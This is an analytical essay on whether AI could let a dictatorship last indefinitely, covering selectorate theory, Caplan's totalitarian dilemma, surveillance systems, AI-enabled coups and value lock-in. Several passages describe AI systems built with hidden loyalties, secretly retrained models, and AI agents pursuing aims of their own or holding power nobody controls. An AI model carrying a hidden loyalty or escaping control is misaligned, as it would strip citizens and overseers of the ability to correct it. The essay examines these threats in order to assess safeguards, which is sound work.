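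Good advice doesn't help a ruler who rejects it, as Stalin did in June 1941 when he dismissed dozens of warnings that Germany was about to invade. Goldstein and Salib argue that democracies can recover from bad policies because voters can notice that things are going badly and vote the government out without knowing which policy is best. Voters seldom judge scientific theories, but a change of leaders can end official support for a false one. Soviet genetics fully recovered only after the party removed Khrushchev.

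An automated researcher might report an unwelcome result more readily than an official would, because it has no career or life to lose. But a ruler who disliked the result could order his engineers to retrain the machine until it gave a different answer.

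## What restrains a ruler who no longer needs free researchers?

Some writers on catastrophic risk fear that AI could help a dictatorship last indefinitely. Their argument, pieced together from several of them, starts from what repression has cost rulers in the past:

1. Rulers have tolerated some freedom because they needed skilled people who were willing to work for them.
2. Rivals overtook, and sometimes conquered, regimes that drove such people away and stagnated.
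3. AI may do the work of those people, so that a ruler loses much less by repressing them.
4. Automated surveillance and automated forces may make repression itself cheaper.
5. A ruler who needs few people and can watch all the others could keep control for a very long time.

If each step were 70 per cent likely given the earlier ones, the whole argument would have about a 17 per cent chance of holding. A lasting dictatorship could also arise in other ways, so this figure is not its overall risk. The claim that AI can replace researchers is still speculative, but there is some historical evidence about the other steps.

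### The people a ruler needs

Andrei Sakharov's career shows how far a ruler's need for a scientist can protect him. While he was designing hydrogen bombs, Sakharov could object to nuclear tests in front of Khrushchev and keep his job. By the time the government punished him, other physicists could design the weapons. It barred him from secret work after his essay in favour of intellectual freedom appeared abroad in 1968, and exiled him to the closed city of Gorky in 1980.

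His value to the state did not protect ordinary citizens, whom it could easily replace. The Soviet state also forced some experts to work in prison design bureaus. China allows chemists a freedom to follow the evidence that it denies historians. Rulers' need for researchers has therefore done little to protect everyone else's freedom, and the end of that need would change less than the argument implies.

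Rulers also need soldiers, police officers, tax collectors and workers, and this need has probably restrained them more than their need for researchers. Goldstein and Salib explain part of it with selectorate theory, in which a leader stays in power by keeping the support of a winning coalition, a group just large enough to keep him in office. Suppose a ruler has $1 billion to spend in a country of ten million people. He can provide clean water worth $300 to each person, or he can give the money to his supporters. If he needs 1,000 supporters, he can give each of them $1 million, and the country goes without clean water. If he needs five million voters, each would get only $200, so clean water is the better way to keep their support.

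If a dictator replaced most of his police and officials with machines, he would need even fewer supporters. An elected leader who did the same would need as many as before, but only as long as elections still decided who held power.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and others, warns that elected governments, too, could lose interest in their citizens. A state that lived mainly on taxes from AI companies' profits would have little reason to listen to people whose labour it no longer taxed. The paper compares such a state to oil states, which can ignore their subjects because they do not depend on their work. Goldstein and Salib reply that an oil state typically owns the oil and needs only a few people to sell it abroad. If private citizens own the AI systems, the government still depends on those owners for taxes, and they can threaten to stop production.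 Goldstein and Salib also point to Norway, which has a lot of oil and a responsive government.

Norway was a democracy long before it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that established democracies can survive a change in where their money comes from. Norway's example is much less reassuring about a dictatorship that owns its data centres, where nobody outside the government could stop production.

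### Rivals across the border

The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues in *A Culture of Growth* (2016) that early modern Europe benefited from being divided into many competing states. Rulers wanted famous scholars at their courts, and a thinker who offended one ruler could move or publish elsewhere. After the Inquisition condemned Galileo, a printer in Leiden published his last great book in 1638. Mokyr thinks scholars also needed a community that crossed borders, so that an idea one state suppressed could still reach readers in others. Competition between states also did terrible harm, since it included the Thirty Years' War.

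In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considered what would happen without such competition. He distinguished authoritarian regimes, which have often lasted a long time, from totalitarian ones, which try to remake human nature and control almost every part of life. The main totalitarian regimes were short-lived, and he asked whether this was inevitable or a matter of luck.

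Caplan thinks it was largely luck that totalitarian rule under Hitler, Stalin and Mao did not last. Only military defeat ended Nazi rule, and Hitler could have avoided defeat with a less aggressive foreign policy. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their successors then chose to kill fewer people. The Soviet and Chinese regimes were most secure when they performed worst, while millions were starving, and they reformed when conditions were comparatively good. Caplan therefore rejects the popular view that they changed because they did not work.

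In Caplan's account, rivals mattered mainly because they gave officials something to compare their own country with. Senior party members travelled, saw that people elsewhere were richer and happier, and lost faith in the system. A regime could prevent this by sealing its borders, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it could not borrow foreign ideas and would fall behind. Caplan called this the totalitarian dilemma. A totalitarian world government would escape it, because its officials would know of nothing better and no rival could overtake it. It could let science stagnate, and might even prefer to, because forbidding all change is easier than working out which changes are dangerous. A world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would be nearly as stable.

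North Korea suggests that stagnation threatens a ruler less than it used to. The country has fallen very far behind its neighbours, yet one family has ruled it since 1948, including through a famine in the 1990s. Since 2006 it has had nuclear weapons to deter an invasion, and Chinese trade and aid have also helped the regime survive.

Automated researchers could ease the dilemma further. Today a closed country has to send scientists abroad or let them deal with foreigners, and some begin to doubt the government. A machine could read every foreign journal and report only the scientific findings. If it could also do original research, the regime could keep its officials ignorant of the outside world and still have modern weapons.

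Most dictatorships would gain little from this because they hardly face the dilemma. Caplan noted that many authoritarian governments make their people prosperous enough that letting them travel and trade carries little danger. China has done so since the 1980s. Competition with other states has pushed it to fund good science, but not to hold elections.

Caplan also estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He put the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and 25 per cent if only one country remained. These estimates imply that he saw at most about a one in five chance of the world coming under a single government. He admitted they were guesses, but they show that he thought the survival of independent states mattered more than anything else he considered.

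### Surveillance that makes repression cheaper

Beraja and colleagues report that Chinese police reduced protests by buying facial recognition software, which is some direct evidence that AI can make repression easier. But Caplan doubted that better surveillance would make a totalitarian regime last longer. The Soviet Union after Stalin kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, without high-tech surveillance. The danger to such a regime came from sceptics inside the party who hid their opinions until they reached the top, as Mikhail Gorbachev may have done.

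In 2008 he worried more about technology that could expose those sceptics, such as brain scans and genetic tests. Language models may offer a cruder way to do this, because they can read everything an official has written over thirty years. It is unknown whether they could pick out a future reformer, and an ambitious official who knew machines were reading his messages would be careful what he wrote.

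Elected governments already use systems with some of the same features as those in dictatorships. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, traced the history of six AI systems from the original idea to current use:

- Flock Safety's cameras in the United States, which read car number plates
- British police vans with live facial recognition
- SlimmeCheck, which Amsterdam built to flag welfare applications for investigation
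- Lavender, which Israel's army has used to identify suspected militants in Gaza
- the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which picks out people for the police to investigate in the Chinese region of Xinjiang
- Sfera, the facial recognition system in Moscow's metro

The researchers found the features that enable authoritarian practices in both democracies and dictatorships, though in different combinations. They had expected these features to differ greatly between the two. Governments pooled administrative records and gave them to the police, rules failed to deter misuse, and systems encoded traits that identified members of vulnerable groups. Staff often failed to check the systems' decisions properly, which made human oversight meaningless.

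Sania and colleagues also found that splitting a system among many organisations did not make it safe. Security agencies that ran a centralised system often escaped formal oversight, but when several companies and agencies shared one, each could treat the harm as someone else's responsibility.

The study does not show that these systems make a democracy less democratic. The researchers chose systems used for surveillance, predictive policing or control of information, and did not compare them with similar systems that lacked the suspect features. They also relied on public documents in English, which are scarce for secret projects. What happens after a fault is found can matter more than a system's design. Amsterdam tested SlimmeCheck on real applications in 2023, found that it was biased and abandoned it, while people in Xinjiang had no comparable way to get rid of the system used there.

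### Soldiers who can refuse

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Officers of the elite units meant to storm the Russian parliament refused to attack, and the coup collapsed within three days. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could remove this kind of restraint by letting a small group seize power without persuading thousands of people to help.

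They describe three ways this could happen. Leaders might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey them alone. Somebody might build a hidden loyalty into systems that other people trust. Or a few people in a company or government might keep the most capable systems for themselves, and use them to plan, persuade and develop weapons while everyone else had weaker ones. Any of these could happen in a democracy, and the people responsible don't need to hold high office when they begin.

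The danger depends on how much of an army or civil service AI runs. An automated force still needs fuel, repairs and spare parts, and as long as people provide these, they can withhold them. This restraint would weaken gradually as machines took over more of the work, which would give legislators some time to notice.

It may also be weaker already than the events of 1991 suggest. *The easiest pathway to control is through executive power*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people seizing power only need most of their opponents to do nothing. If every step is legally ambiguous and resisting it is personally risky, most officials will wait, and by the time the purpose is clear it may be too late. The essay also warns against relying on the record of rich and stable democracies, because there are few independent cases. Argentina was among the world's richest countries before its long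 series of coups, and Chile was a stable democracy until 1973. Coups and overreach by elected leaders have both happened without robots, so AI would add to a danger that already exists.

### Whether control could become permanent

Even a ruler with an obedient army eventually dies, and Stalin and Mao could not decide what their successors would want. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AI could let an institution keep its goals for ever. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do practically any mental work a person can. Lock-in is a state in which nobody can displace a regime or set of values for a very long time.

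Finnveden and his co-authors propose an institution that resembles a constitution with its own judges and police. It would record its goals in detail and store AI systems that understood them. Other AI systems would carry out the goals and consult the stored ones in unforeseen cases. People change their minds and die, but the institution could compare an AI system that began to behave oddly with an earlier copy and replace it. The co-authors think this could preserve a tyrant's goals or a bill of rights for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

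Copying makes digital records extremely durable. Suppose ten sites each hold the full record, each has a 1 per cent chance of losing it in any year, and lost copies are then restored from the surviving sites. If the losses are independent, the chance that all ten sites lose the record in the same year is one in a hundred billion billion. This calculation does not hold if one event can destroy every site, or if all the copies share a flaw. Finnveden and his co-authors therefore assume a dominant institution whose military and economic power nobody can challenge.

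Goldstein and Salib object that no institution in history has been dominant in this sense. Even the British Empire at its height governed only about a quarter of the world's people and had powerful rivals. They therefore think the main question about lock-in is how such an institution could arise, which *AGI and Lock-in* largely leaves aside. Elections, separate branches of government and individual rights all exist to prevent such dominance. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious route to it if AGI appears in liberal democracies, and they doubt that many countries would agree to a permanent settlement when they could instead make revisable treaties and laws.

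*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a similar difficulty. A regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government. Then it would have to eliminate foreign competition and resistance at home, and prevent political and social change.

The main argument against this reassurance is that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything, could end the balance of power no matter who builds it. If AI speeds up its own development, a small lead may become a large one. The United States has led China in AI by an average of seven months. If AI research effort grew between fivefold and 25-fold a year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, a country with that lead would have 2.6 to 6.5 times its rival's research effort and might make discoveries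 two to four times as fast. An elected government with such a lead could be as hard to restrain as a dictator. If nobody could control the AI, the AI itself would hold that power.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested to Caplan that the first country to achieve a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might subjugate the rest. Caplan answered that, with modern communications, no country could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough to do that. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945 and did not take over the world, but it had few bombs at first and its leaders did not want another great war.

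Faster research alone would not give anyone dominance. A country that is far behind can still retaliate with nuclear missiles from submarines, unless its rival learns to find the submarines or stop the missiles. So the argument depends on particular military discoveries that superintelligence might not make. Goldstein and Salib's reply is convincing if AI develops slowly enough for other countries to catch up or form alliances. It is much less convincing if one developer gains a decisive advantage within months. The lack of a historical precedent is weak evidence because the technology itself is unprecedented.

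Goldstein and Salib also reply that AI agents may have aims of their own. A dictator who replaced his army with them would then have to bargain with them, as earlier rulers did with their generals. That might restrain him, but it would not necessarily help anyone else, since agents that disobey a dictator might not care about his subjects. Developers are also trying hard to build systems without such aims, and this reply becomes weaker the more they succeed.

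They also argue that being able to remove rulers becomes more valuable as the future becomes more uncertain. Suppose a bad policy costs a country $10 billion a year, voters end it after five years on average, and a dictator keeps it for 40. Elections then save $350 billion for each bad policy. This is an average of $35 billion per new policy if 10 per cent of new policies are bad, and $175 billion if half are. Leaders will probably make more bad decisions in a period of rapid change, when they have little experience to guide them. Longer lives would make elections more valuable still, because a dictator could keep his mistakes in place for longer. This is a strong reason to want elections, but it does not make them more likely to survive, because a ruler who can stay in power indefinitely does not have to care how much his subjects would gain from replacing him.

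### Safeguards, and the danger of arming others

Proposed safeguards are mostly meant to stop any one group from controlling the best AI. Some would also give more people dangerous abilities, so any assessment needs to consider both effects.

One possible restraint is competition among several AI developers. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If one company's models had a hidden loyalty, the others could help to detect it or keep essential services running. This would work badly if the models shared the same weaknesses, or if one government could give orders to every company. Having more developers also gives criminals and foreign states more places to steal a powerful model from, and each developer may cut corners to stay ahead of the others. A few well-protected companies under different governments would provide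 much of the benefit of having dozens, with less risk.

Outside evaluators who work inside AI companies would add very little to the risk of misuse, because they can inspect a model without passing it on. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting such evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators could look for hidden loyalties in models and check who was using the most capable systems before release. Their value depends on details such as whether they can see internal models and publish their findings without permission. A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise, and evaluators who discover a plot can only report it to someone who can stop it.

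Legal limits on whom AI systems obey would restrain a ruler more directly. They could make a military system refuse to help arrest members of parliament, whoever gave the order. They could also make it refuse to help a terrorist, so this safeguard could restrain rulers without arming others.

Rulers can change the laws meant to restrain them. The Nazi government dismissed Jewish professors under a statute, and an AI system that simply followed the law would have helped carry it out. Developers could instead require separate bodies, such as a court and a legislature, to agree before a system would assist with exceptional measures. But the system would still have to decide what to do when those bodies disagree, and giving it more freedom to judge for itself also gives it more power. These limits would also be worthless if the head of state could have the system secretly retrained, so outsiders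 would need to inspect it.

Wide access to advanced AI would prevent a small group from having abilities that nobody else could match. Caplan took a similar approach to new technology in general, favouring freedom for individuals and heavy scrutiny of governments. He thought cheap genetic screening for personality would lower the risk of a lasting totalitarian world government to 3 per cent if parents could use it freely, but raise it to 10 per cent under extensive government regulation. Parents want different things for their children, whereas a government might want everyone to be obedient.

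AI differs from that example because one user can do enormous harm to others. If a model could help people make biological weapons, giving it to everyone would include the few who want to use such weapons. A company also cannot take back a model once it has let anyone download it. Goldstein and Salib suggest that leaders who had more to fear from armed citizens would have more reason to share wealth with them. Such leaders might equally respond with harsher surveillance, and frightened citizens might support it. Caplan warned that exaggerated fear of disasters could lead people to accept a world government that later became totalitarian; a real disaster would be an even better excuse for creating one.

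Davidson and colleagues propose sharing the most advanced AI systems with several groups, which is much safer than releasing them to everybody. Legislatures, courts, opposition parties and universities could have AI advisers that are as capable as the government's but won't help make weapons. They could then check official claims and notice an attempt to seize power. The government would still have stronger military systems than its critics, so those systems would need the strictest limits on which orders they obey.

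Only people who already have enough power can impose any of these measures. A legislature can require outside inspection while the president still needs its votes and the army still consists of people who might refuse an unlawful order. If it waits until machines have replaced those soldiers, it may be unable to enforce the law.

### A productive tyranny

In a passage from *1984* that Caplan quotes, an official of the ruling party predicts, "When we are omnipotent we shall have no more need of science." A future dictatorship might instead have excellent science. Automated researchers could cure cancer and design better crops while the police imprisoned anyone who criticised the government, and an outsider would learn nothing about the prisoners from the country's publications and patents.

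A count of deaths might miss the harm of totalitarian rule. By Caplan's figures, totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but he thought future ones might kill far fewer. Drugs or genetic engineering could make people docile enough to want to do what the government asked, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Most people survive even a murderous regime, and three quarters of Cambodians were still alive after three years of Khmer Rouge rule. Yet Caplan suggested that totalitarianism without end might be worse than human extinction.

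People who disagree with that comparison can still accept that permanent rule without consent would be a catastrophe, however many diseases it cured. Its subjects and their descendants could not leave, object or try another way of living. Someone who defends freedom only because it produces more discoveries has no argument against a ruler whose machines produce just as many.
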